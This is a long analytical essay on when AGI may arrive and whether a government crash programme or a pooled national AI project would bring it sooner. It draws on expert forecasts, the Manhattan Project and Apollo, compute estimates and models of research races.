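Some of the gap comes from the panel's definition of AGI. The system has to be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could match ordinary professionals at nearly everything and still not qualify because it was poor at one job. Waiting for most of the panel to agree would probably add more time.

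The panellists may also be reacting slowly. They expected the length of the longest task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability to rise from 1.5 hours at the start of the survey to between 3 and 4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected AI to reach 8-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the length kept doubling about every four months, AI would reach 8 hours around the end of 2026.

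A bad forecast of one coding benchmark doesn't prove that the 2050 date is wrong. A panellist could expect rapid progress on software and still think that the last few occupations will take decades to automate. But Sarma and colleagues report, from limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. The panel's date falls within that range, since 2050 was 24 years away in 2026.

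The panellists could also allow for wars, regulation or a collapse in investment, which the models mostly leave out. A forecaster should therefore add a delay for political interference to a model's date, but adding the same delay to the panel's date may count it twice.

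## What past crash programmes show about concentrated effort

Most forecasting models assume that AI spending will follow a trend. A government could break that trend with a crash programme. People who favour one usually cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or Apollo, which put the first people on the Moon.

Either case shows that concentrated effort speeds up technology only if the goal was feasible with the science of the time, a shortage of money was holding it back, and the result would otherwise have come much later. Even then, the speed-up may have come from the larger total effort rather than from its concentration, since nobody tried giving the same money to several independent projects.

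### The Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt gave secret, tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942 and final approval in December. The first test came two years and seven months after final approval, in July 1945. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost at about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946. The original estimate was $148 million, though it covered only the period to 1944. The project's managers could spend about 15 times that estimate because congressional leaders gave them virtually unlimited funding without knowing what it was for.

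| Programme | Fiscal years | Cost (2008 dollars) | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Federal energy research at its peak | 1975–1980 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The first two programmes took the same share of GDP at their peaks. The Manhattan Project took a smaller share of federal spending only because total federal spending was so high during the war.

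Physicists already understood the uranium bomb fairly well in 1942. According to a commenter in the online discussion *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, they mainly lacked two numbers: the critical mass of uranium-235 (the amount that sustains an explosive chain reaction) and the rate at which a plant could separate it from ordinary uranium. Dividing the first by the second gives the time needed. Early estimates of the critical mass varied about tenfold, which implied anything from one year to ten. The commenter admits this is a simplification, but the United States did drop a uranium bomb on Japan without testing the design first, and the remaining problem was largely production, which money can solve.

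The Manhattan Project's managers were unsure which production method would work, so they paid for several. They built uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium plants at Hanford in Washington State. When they reviewed the options in November 1942, the team working on gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through a fine barrier, had no reliable barrier and had not produced any uranium-235. The managers kept that method going anyway, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. The project therefore concentrated money and authority while pursuing several technical approaches at once.

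Without a crash programme, the atomic bomb could plausibly have come much later, because no private company had a reason to build the plants it required. We can't use the Soviet test of 1949 to estimate how much later, since Soviet scientists had access to stolen designs and knew that a bomb worked.

### Whether centrifuges would have been faster

Many scientists initially thought that centrifuges were the best way to enrich uranium. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, which lets operators draw off the lighter ones. Jesse Beams's group at the University of Virginia received much of the early funding for isotope separation. But the project's leaders dropped centrifuges from their production plans in the November 1942 review, and the Army ended its support in January 1944. Officials doubted the method would produce enough uranium in time, according to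 the Nuclear Museum's *Jesse Beams*, but it later became the most efficient way to enrich uranium.

The same commenter argues that centrifuges would have produced a bomb about a year earlier, in 1944. This estimate comes from Gregory Benford's novel *The Berlin Project* and depends on a centrifuge design that a German prisoner of war in the Soviet Union developed in the early 1950s. The commenter accepts that nobody in 1942 could reasonably have known to choose it.

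Accounts differ on how close the American design was to working. The Nuclear Museum reports that Beams's machine used huge amounts of energy and broke down after short runs. Reed, in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, found that engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at nearly production speed, had enriched uranium about as well as theory predicted, and had drawn up plans for production plants. Both accounts could be right, because a prototype can reach that speed and still be too fragile for a plant that needs hundreds or thousands of machines running continuously.

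Abandoning the gas centrifuge may have been right for a wartime bomb and still have set the United States back later. According to *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009), the country initially led the world in centrifuge design but dropped the technology while it was immature, and later learned from its spies how far the Soviets had taken it. A tight deadline favours methods that already work, even when another method has more potential.

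### Apollo

Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human in space, and astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969. NASA needed much bigger rockets and a lot of engineering, but it didn't need new physics. Unlike the Manhattan Project, NASA compared several ways of reaching its goal mostly on paper, chose one in 1962 and built that.

Estimates of Apollo's share of the federal budget differ by a factor of two. The 2.2 per cent in the table covers Apollo alone in 1966, when it cost $3.0 billion. CBS News' *Apollo 11* gives 4.4 per cent for the same year, but that covers all of NASA, including its other science and spaceflight work. The larger figure is right for the country's total spending on space but too high for the Moon landing alone.

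Estimates of the total cost also depend on what they include. Dreier, in *A new accounting for Apollo*, rebuilt the accounts from NASA's budget documents because the usual sources disagreed:

| What the total covers | Cost at the time |
|---|---|
| NASA's commonly cited detailed figures | $19.4 billion |
| Direct research and development, as Dreier reconstructs it | $20.6 billion |
| The above plus buildings, overheads and tracking stations | $25.8 billion |
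| The above plus Gemini and the robotic Moon missions | $28.0 billion |

NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, which is close to Dreier's third figure. His annual figures would raise Apollo's share of federal spending in 1966 from 2.2 to about 2.4 per cent, so the accounting disputes affect the peak share much less than the choice between counting Apollo alone and counting all of NASA.

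The evidence that money affected the date is better for Apollo than for the bomb. Spending peaked three years before the landing, and The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* credits this early funding with helping NASA meet its deadline. NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis, is a rough comparison. According to Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026), Apollo cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars up to its first landing, while Artemis will have cost roughly $105 billion by the same point. By March 2026 Artemis had run for about as long as Apollo took to reach the Moon, but had not landed anyone. Artemis also has different aims and safety standards, so money is unlikely to explain the whole difference in speed.

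### The rising cost of finishing sooner

The economist F. M. Scherer, who studied American weapons programmes in the 1960s, argued that each further month cut from a schedule costs more than the one before. Managers in a hurry start later stages before earlier ones have finished, so a mistake can force them to redo expensive work. Adding engineers to a task helps less and less. Managers also have to pay for several approaches at once, although they will need only one.

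Trying several approaches in parallel saves time but quickly becomes expensive. Suppose each approach takes a year to try and has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. Trying them one at a time takes an average of two years and two approaches. Trying four at once gives a 94 per cent chance of success within one year, at twice the average cost of trying them one at a time. Trying eight doubles the cost again but raises the chance only to 99.6 per cent.

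The compute needed to save time rises in a similar way. In the worked example, where a one-off 5-fold jump in training compute saved about eight months, saving t years takes 12^t times as much compute. Saving six months takes about 3.5 times as much, one year takes 12 times, and two years takes 144 times, so even a very rich government would soon run out of chips to buy.

Going slowly can also be expensive. The Planetary Society argues that underfunding space projects early on leaves hard problems unsolved and raises total costs. Scherer's trade-off therefore applies to schedules that are already faster than the cheapest one.

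### Programmes that missed their goals

American energy research in the late 1970s was funded as heavily as Apollo but had no comparable success. The government spent an average of $7 billion a year on it from 1975 to 1980, in 2008 dollars, and President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". The Congressional Research Service names several differences from the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The energy programmes had conflicting goals, since the government wanted energy to be cheap, clean and secure. They also needed private customers, while the government itself was the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, set up to support large alternative fuel projects, closed in 1986 after oil prices fell.

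Japan's Fifth Generation project is a closer comparison for AI. The trade ministry began it in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason by making many logical inferences in parallel, and spent roughly $400 million on it. The researchers built working machines, but ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that few people wanted the specialised ones, and logic programming did not lead to human-like intelligence. More money would probably have bought better versions of the same machines.

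The US "war on cancer" began in 1971, when President Nixon asked for the kind of effort that had split the atom and reached the Moon. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. American cancer death rates kept rising until 1991 and have since fallen by about a third. The research contributed to that fall, but the original hopes were unrealistic because biologists in 1971 did not understand how normal cells become cancerous. The European Union's Human Brain Project had a similar problem. Its goal was to simulate a whole human brain, but it spent €1 billion over ten years without doing so. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many scientists had objected from the start that the necessary technology did not exist.

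Other transformative technologies had no crash programme. Electric power and the car came from many competing inventors and companies. The War Department gave Samuel Langley $50,000 to build a powered aircraft, but it crashed into the Potomac River nine days before the Wright brothers flew. The Wrights had paid for their work with profits from their bicycle business. In AI, the transformer came from a 2017 paper by eight researchers, most of them at Google.

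### The bias in citing successes

People who propose a new crash programme tend to compare it with famous successes. Suppose governments launched 20 such programmes and four succeeded. If people remember all four successes but only one of the 16 failures, the success rate looks like 80 per cent instead of 20. Nobody has a complete list of past crash programmes, partly because few historians study cancelled projects, so the true rate is unknown.

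A second bias would remain even with a complete list. Governments tend to spend most on goals that experts already consider achievable, so programmes with large budgets could succeed more often than small ones even if the money had no effect. Comparing big programmes with small ones would remove this bias only if their goals had been equally difficult and equally close to being achieved.

### Large teams and new ideas

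Concentration might also affect what kind of research people do. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The version that *Nature* published in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covered more than 65 million. They wanted to know whether later researchers cited a work instead of its sources, which suggests that it replaced them, or together with its sources, which suggests that it built on them. They scored each work with the formula

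D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later works that cite the work but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the sources. The score runs from −1 for work that only develops earlier ideas to 1 for work that completely displaces them.

As team size rose from one to 50, the disruptiveness of the work fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72 per cent more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Some of this reflects the kinds of research that large and small teams do. But comparing the same scientists across teams of different sizes, and allowing for subject matter, still left nearly two thirds of the effect.

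*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) seriously challenges this finding. Larger teams cite more sources, and the longer a paper's list of sources, the more likely a later paper is to cite one of them too, which lowers the first paper's score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted sources from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of solo authors, the relationship reversed. They then scored each of about 47 million papers against one source at a time and averaged the results. On this measure, the mean score rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They don't claim that adding people to a team causes more disruption.

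Lingfei Wu, who led the original study, replied with two colleagues within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They argue that the new measure makes almost everything look disruptive. If a paper cites a source with fewer than half as many citations as its own, the score for that pair can't be negative, so a long list of little-cited sources pushes the paper's average up. For example, a Nobel Prize-winning physics paper that extended another team's discovery scores −0.55 on the old measure and 0.61 on the new one. They also found that, among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams were still more likely to produce the most strongly developmental work. However, this doesn't show that small teams produce more of the most disruptive work, which is at the other end of the scale.

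The dispute is too recent to settle, and neither result applies neatly to a crash programme. A team in these studies is the list of authors on one paper, and a huge project can contain hundreds of small teams. The original pattern also failed to hold in computing and engineering, which include AI and where researchers publish mostly at conferences that the data left out. Another finding from 2017 may matter more, which is that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 funded by large government agencies. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers, or the need to follow an approved plan, may be responsible, and a government AGI project could have both.

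### What AGI researchers expected from more money

In March 2009 Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on AGI in Washington. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the others worked at research organisations or technology companies. All but four were actively doing AI research. They estimated when AI would pass a third-grade school test, pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, do Nobel-quality science, and exceed human intelligence. They then estimated the dates again, assuming AGI research received $100 billion a year, about 14 times Apollo's average annual spending after inflation.

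The median respondent gave AI a 10 per cent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. An extra $100 billion moved the predictions by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. But a typing error changed the amount to $1 billion on some respondents' forms, so the pooled answers may understate what the group expected from $100 billion.

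Their comments suggest that the error did not cause the scepticism. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that many respondents expected progress to depend on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers. "AGI requires more theoretical study than real investment," one of them wrote. Another thought the field's tools would need time to develop even in a crash programme. Several believed massive funding would slow the work because scholars would turn to administration and making money. One feared it would lead to corruption and the suppression of dissenting views.

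Several respondents recommended modest grants to many groups with different approaches instead of a Manhattan Project for one approach, and some mentioned the Fifth Generation project as a warning. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the peer-reviewed account of the survey, also reports that the experts doubted the value of massive funding, "especially if it is concentrated in relatively few approaches".

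Goertzel and colleagues consider these views sincere because the respondents would have benefited most from the money. That is reasonable, although such a large sum might have gone mostly to big universities and companies rather than to this small community. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on building AGI, so they were probably more optimistic about its arrival than other AI researchers.

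Spending has since far exceeded the survey's figure, but most of the $770 billion that the biggest cloud companies are expected to invest in 2026 is not for AGI research. If a quarter of it went to research and training at the leading developers, which is probably an overestimate, that would be about $190 billion. Spending on AGI research could therefore be above or below $100 billion, and very little of it goes to the theoretical work that the respondents had in mind.

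Later progress in AI is evidence against the respondents' view of the value of money. AI improved largely because developers trained bigger models on more chips, which cost money. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. This was 15 years before the survey's median date for passing the Turing test, although the test was easier than the one-hour version that the survey's organisers had recommended to people who asked. It is also hard to know how much of the progress the money caused, because much of the spending came after AI had started to look profitable.

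The respondents' advice to fund many approaches has held up better. No specific technical approach in the survey had strong support from more than a few respondents, and the largest group favoured probability theory. Most of the progress since then has come from neural networks, which were also on the list. If these experts had jointly chosen one approach in 2009, they would quite likely have chosen the wrong one.

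### When concentration helps, and whether AGI qualifies

The successes and failures suggest five conditions under which a crash programme is likely to bring a result forward:

| Condition | Manhattan Project | Apollo | 1970s energy research | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers know a route to the goal | Yes | Yes | For some technologies | Disputed |
| Money can quickly buy what is scarce | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
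| Everyone can tell when the project has succeeded | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Funding continues without early profits | Yes | Yes | No | So far |
| Nobody else would get there soon | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |

These conditions come from a few cases, chosen partly because they are famous, so they are better for spotting weak analogies than for calculating a probability of success.

If scaling is enough to reach AGI, researchers already know a route, and their position resembles that of physicists in 1942, who knew roughly what to build but not how much material an atomic bomb would take. If an important idea is missing, building AGI is more like trying to cure cancer in 1971, and nobody could sensibly promise a date for AGI.

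A crash programme could buy chips, but it would find it harder to increase their supply than the Manhattan Project found it to produce bomb material. Oak Ridge and Hanford were producing that material within about two and a half years of final approval, roughly half the time it takes to build a leading-edge chip factory, so for the first few years a national project would mostly take chips from other users.

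AGI is also harder to recognise as a finished goal than an explosion or a Moon landing, because forecasters can't agree on what would count as AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, contrast a bomb, which has one use, with AGI, which they expect to be a general-purpose technology with many. A vague goal may matter less here than it did for energy, because AI developers can measure progress with each training run. But an AGI project might still struggle to decide when to stop, or which abilities to work on first.

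The atomic bomb and the Moon landing had no commercial market, so governments had to pay for them. AI developers already have customers, and investors have so far been willing to cover their losses. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4 per cent of GDP at their peaks, which Chessen and Martell equate with about $100 billion a year today. The cloud companies plan to invest nearly eight times that in 2026, although only part of this may go towards AGI. A government that wanted to bring AGI forward would therefore be adding to a large existing effort, and should expect a smaller gain than the historical cases suggest. The gain would be larger if private investment had collapsed first.

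The project's choice of methods would also matter. Chessen and Martell want public money to support alternatives to transformer-based AI because private investment is so heavily concentrated in generative AI. The Manhattan Project could build several kinds of plant because it had almost unlimited money and each plant could add to the supply of bomb material. An AGI project would have a limited stock of chips, so using some for alternative approaches would leave fewer for its largest training run.

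## What pooling resources in a single AGI project would change

Some American writers and officials want the United States to gather its leading AI developers, or at least their chips, into one national project. The project would have several times more compute than any company has now. In the worked example, pooling brings AGI forward by roughly seven to thirteen months if the merged organisation does research as well as the separate companies did. If the merger slows research enough, the gain disappears.

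### The proposals and what the government has done

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of such a project in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his account, the leading developers merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The government need not own the companies, and might work with them as the Pentagon does with Boeing. He expects this because he thinks start-ups can't keep their models safe from Chinese spies, and officials won't leave such a powerful weapon to a chief executive.

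In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first of its 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, the commission described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a much higher standard than matching human professionals. According to the online discussion *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), the commission also wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI companies. Such contracts would add money but would not necessarily pool the companies' resources.

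The closest thing the US government has set up to a single AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025. It brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and national laboratories to apply AI to science, according to the government's page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Officials compare its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but its money goes to fields such as nuclear energy and new materials. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the federal commitment exceeded $5 billion and the Department of Energy had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. AI developers have pledged another $2.4 billion worth of compute, according to *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall.

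On 4 October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, but it is not a research laboratory (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*, 2026). A Justice Department task force announced in November deals with law enforcement (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office the same month but kept the same programmes (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

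On 3 December, administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed on dates by which the companies would hire outside auditors and adopt internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures did not include building AGI or combining the companies' chips.

### How large a national training run could be

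Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an essay for Epoch AI, estimated how much compute an American project could put into one training run by the end of 2027. They gave it $244 billion a year for three years, which is the share of GDP that NASA received at its peak. (Apollo alone took about half of that.) Their calculation is

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × (2.2 × 10^10) × (8.64 × 10^6) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

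They assume that 80 per cent of the money buys hardware. In the first year, each dollar of hardware can perform 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second. This improves by 30 per cent a year, and the bracket adds up three years of purchases. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed. The final 2 accounts for chips working twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

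The arithmetic is right, but Berg and Ho describe this run as about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, when it would be about 5,700 times the size. The larger multiple fits their headline estimate of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. As a second method, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American companies and got about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They write that these chips could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, but the first calculation's speed assumptions give about 1.9 × 10^29, close to the headline estimate.

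The estimate that the project would be about two years ahead of trend is slightly high. If the largest training runs grow 4-fold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, they reach 1.2 × 10^29 in mid-2029 and 2 × 10^29 late that year. A national run of that size at the end of 2027 would therefore be 1.5 to 1.8 years early. At the 5-fold growth that Epoch AI now estimates, it would be about one year early.

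Berg and Ho seem to underestimate how much power the national project would need. They calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, somewhat more than New York City uses on average. New gas plants planned for 2027 would supply 8.8 GW, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first. But the calculation assumes that a chip running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed uses only 40 per cent of its maximum power. A chip still uses a good deal of power while it waits for data. Without that reduction, the project would need 18.5 GW. OpenAI had 1.9 GW for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Based on that ratio, the project would need about 15 GW if chips became twice as efficient by 2027.

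Several other things could make the run smaller or later. The third year's purchases provide 42 per cent of the compute, but chips delivered in late 2027 would not be running by the end of the year. Developers also normally run smaller experiments and tests before a big run, and these take time however many chips they own. Berg and Ho suggest this may be one reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. Berg and Ho also leave out the effect of such large purchases on chip prices. The government might also start a national project because of a war over Taiwan, which could cut off most of the chips the project needed.

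### More money or more pooling

Most of the speed-up in this estimate comes from pooling, because the government's budget roughly matches what American companies were going to spend anyway. Berg and Ho projected that the whole country would spend about $230 billion a year on hardware. The project would get ahead by putting these chips under one organisation and using all of them for one training run. They estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much compute and gain about a year.

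A company could use all its chips for one training run without merging with anyone. By the same arithmetic, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could have performed 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 24 times as many as Grok 4's training run used. But OpenAI needs most of those chips for experiments and customers. A national project might not have customers, but stopping its experiments for three months would slow improvements to its methods.

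The big cloud companies are now expected to invest $770 billion in 2026, though not all of it is for AI. That exceeds the $732 billion that the Apollo-scale national project would spend over three years. The five best-equipped developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. If that total quadruples every year, in early 2027 it will reach the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected from pooling the whole country's chips. At the same growth rate, OpenAI alone would reach 27 million at the end of 2027.

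Another $244 billion a year of public money would add about a third to the cloud companies' 2026 investment. If chip makers could increase output to match, the world would eventually have up to 1.3 times as much AI compute. In the worked example, a 1.3-fold jump in training compute brings AGI forward by about six weeks. At first the extra money would have a smaller effect, because chips are already scarce.

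A government could still contribute things that money can't easily buy. It could let companies merge despite antitrust law, take over chips now used for other work, and give data centres priority for power and permits. It could also replace private investment if that collapsed, but it probably couldn't provide the $8 trillion that 4-fold growth might require in 2030. That is about 26 per cent of the GDP used to calculate the $244 billion budget, and a democracy is unlikely to spend so much outside a major war.

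### The worked example with pooled compute

Suppose pooling multiplies the leading project's compute by 4.5, the middle of the range in Berg and Ho. At 4-fold growth, this saves

ln 4.5 / ln 4 ≈ 1.1 years of compute growth.

Effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so if methods don't speed up, AGI comes sooner by only

ln 4.5 / ln 12 ≈ 0.6 years.

As with the earlier 5-fold jump, pooling saves more time if the extra experiment compute also improves methods. With λ/β at 0.79, methods eventually become 4.5^0.79, or about 3.3, times as efficient as they would have been without pooling. Under the ideas equation with λ equal to 1, most of this improvement comes within a year. Effective compute ends up about 15 times higher (4.5 × 3.3), which saves about 1.1 years (ln 15 / ln 12). The wait for AGI falls from 2.8 years to about 1.7, compared with 2.2 if methods don't speed up.

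The answer depends on how much developers already learn from one another. Pooling multiplies the leader's experiment compute, but the country still runs roughly the same number of experiments. The answer is nearer 0.6 years if papers, conversations and job changes already spread most discoveries, because the merged project then gains few new ones, and nearer 1.1 years if companies keep their best methods secret.

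The gain also depends on whose chips the project gets. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, with OpenAI as the leader, except in the middle row.

| What the project pools | Increase over the leader's compute | AGI sooner if methods don't speed up | AGI sooner if methods respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used by the five best-equipped developers | 3.5-fold | 0.5 years | 0.9 years |
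| Berg and Ho's estimate for a national project | 4.5-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |
| Every running AI chip not owned by Chinese companies | 8.7-fold | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |

The last row is an upper limit because it assumes the project takes every chip from customers, including customers in allied countries. These gains will shrink if the market concentrates on its own. If two companies controlled nearly all of the world's compute in equal shares, merging them would only double the leader's compute and save three to six months.

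A forecaster must also allow for the chance that no national project happens. With a 20 per cent chance of pooling, the expected AGI date moves by only about six to eleven weeks. Aschenbrenner considers a government project practically inevitable. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) disputes that it would have to be a single project. The rising cost of training should reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, a second developer can take half the revenue and still make a profit. A government worried about national security could also contract with several companies, as it does in defence.

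### How a merger could slow research

Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and less innovative, but doesn't know whether this would outweigh the extra compute. The worked example shows how much innovation would have to fall for that to happen. Pooling increases compute only once, but the delay from slower research grows the longer the slowdown lasts. The table gives the yearly improvement in methods at which a 4.5-fold jump in training compute no longer saves any time, compared with the 3-fold yearly improvement the separate companies achieve.

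| Effective compute needed, relative to today | Wait without pooling | Yearly improvement at which pooling saves no time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.9 years | 1.3-fold |
| 1,000 times | 2.8 years | 1.7-fold |
| 10,000 times | 3.7 years | 2.0-fold |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 years | 2.3-fold |

If AGI is close, bureaucracy would have to be very damaging to cancel the gain from pooling resources. If AGI requires a 1,000-fold improvement, bureaucracy would have to halve the rate of improvement on a logarithmic scale, net of any benefit from more experiments. If it requires a million-fold improvement, cutting the rate by a quarter would be enough. A national project to reach AGI sooner therefore makes more sense to someone who already thinks AGI is near.

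The merger would also take time. If moving staff and combining computer systems stopped progress for seven months, that would cancel the smaller gain of 0.6 years. Governments can be slow to start, too. *Situational Awareness* mentions that the physicist Leo Szilard believed slow officials had delayed the atomic bomb by at least a year.

Competition between companies protects the field from the mistakes of any one company's managers. If one company backs the wrong method or organises its teams badly, another can overtake it. A merged project might choose the best of the existing managers, but it might equally choose the best-connected ones. Nobody outside the project would have enough chips to show that a different method worked better.

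Secrecy could also slow research. Aschenbrenner wants researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and less freedom to leave. Some would refuse, and the project might reject many foreign researchers. Chessen and Martell argue that knowledge of modern AI has already spread so widely that trying to contain it would probably fail, and would slow American progress. But a merger would let researchers from rival companies share methods they now hide from one another. If this made the leader's methods 1.5 times as efficient, it would save about two months. The companies could also stop repeating one another's experiments.

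A government might also want the chips for something other than AGI. Townhall proposes that the Genesis Mission concentrate on curing cancer, and that AI developers commit at least 75 per cent of their compute to serving businesses, researchers and the public. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so this rule would have halved its research compute, setting it back half a year at the 4-fold growth rate.

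### Research races

Economists have asked how the number of competitors affects the date of an invention. The standard models come from Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and from Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980). In both, the first project to succeed takes the whole prize. Each project succeeds at a constant yearly rate h, which it can raise by spending more. If there are n equal projects, the average wait for the first success is

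1 / (n × h) years.

The models differ in when projects pay for their research. Loury assumes that each pays the whole cost, K, at the start. Lee and Wilde assume that each pays k a year until somebody wins. If V is the value of the prize, r is the discount rate and a is the combined success rate of all the rivals, a project's expected profit is

Loury: V × h / (r + a + h) − K

Lee and Wilde: (V × h − k) / (r + a + h)

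In Loury's model, once there are at least two projects, each further rival makes the others spend less because they are more likely to lose their investment. In Lee and Wilde's model, further rivals make every project spend more because the race ends sooner, which lowers the total cost of extra effort, and because a slow project is more likely to lose. In both models, more rivals bring the first success sooner.

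The table shows an invented case with a discount rate of 10 per cent and costs that rise with the square of h. The prize in each model is set so that a lone project takes five years on average.

| Number of projects | Loury: success rate of each | Loury: average wait | Lee and Wilde: success rate of each | Lee and Wilde: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 5.0 years | 0.20 | 5.0 years |
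| 2 | 0.21 | 2.4 years | 0.29 | 1.7 years |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1.2 years | 0.36 | 0.6 years |

AI development has elements of both models. Data centres and long contracts are hard to cancel, as in Loury's model, while salaries and short rentals are yearly costs, as in Lee and Wilde's. But AI developers don't compete for a single prize. A company with the second-best AI system can still earn billions, which weakens the incentive to race.

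These results also can't be applied directly to pooling, because each new rival in the models brings its own money, while a merger of AI companies leaves the total number of chips unchanged. Suppose a project's success rate is proportional to its resources raised to the power γ. Dividing a fixed total among n equal, independent projects then multiplies the combined success rate by n^(1−γ). Five projects together have 2.2 times the success rate of one pooled project if γ is 0.5, but less than half if γ is 1.5.

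The value of γ depends on what AGI still needs. If it needs a new idea, γ is probably below 1, because a group with five times the chips is unlikely to be five times as inventive. If it needs one very large training run, dividing the chips could leave every project too small, and pooling would bring AGI sooner. Separate projects also won't help much unless their chances of success are independent. If five companies trained similar models on similar data and one failed, the others would probably fail for the same reason.

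### Competition with other countries

Merging American developers would reduce competition at home but might increase it abroad. Forethought thinks China could respond by pooling its own developers. Pooling there would have little direct effect on the AGI date at first, because at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned only about half as much AI compute as OpenAI alone was using, though some also rent chips abroad. Chessen and Martell believe China could make up for its weaker chips by using more of them, because it builds power plants quickly. It planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. That advantage would matter more if AGI took until the 2030s.

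China might also try to slow the American project. Forethought mentions a blockade of Taiwan, which could delay the project by far more than the year or so gained from pooling. Chinese spies would try harder to steal the project's models, although a single project should be easier to protect. A successful theft would help China catch up, but it would not by itself make the first AGI arrive sooner.

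Chessen and Martell prefer an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo, partly because they think a secret military one could start an arms race. But American officials already describe AI as a race. When Clayton took over the Super Intelligence Force, he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026).

### Whether one project would be easier to slow

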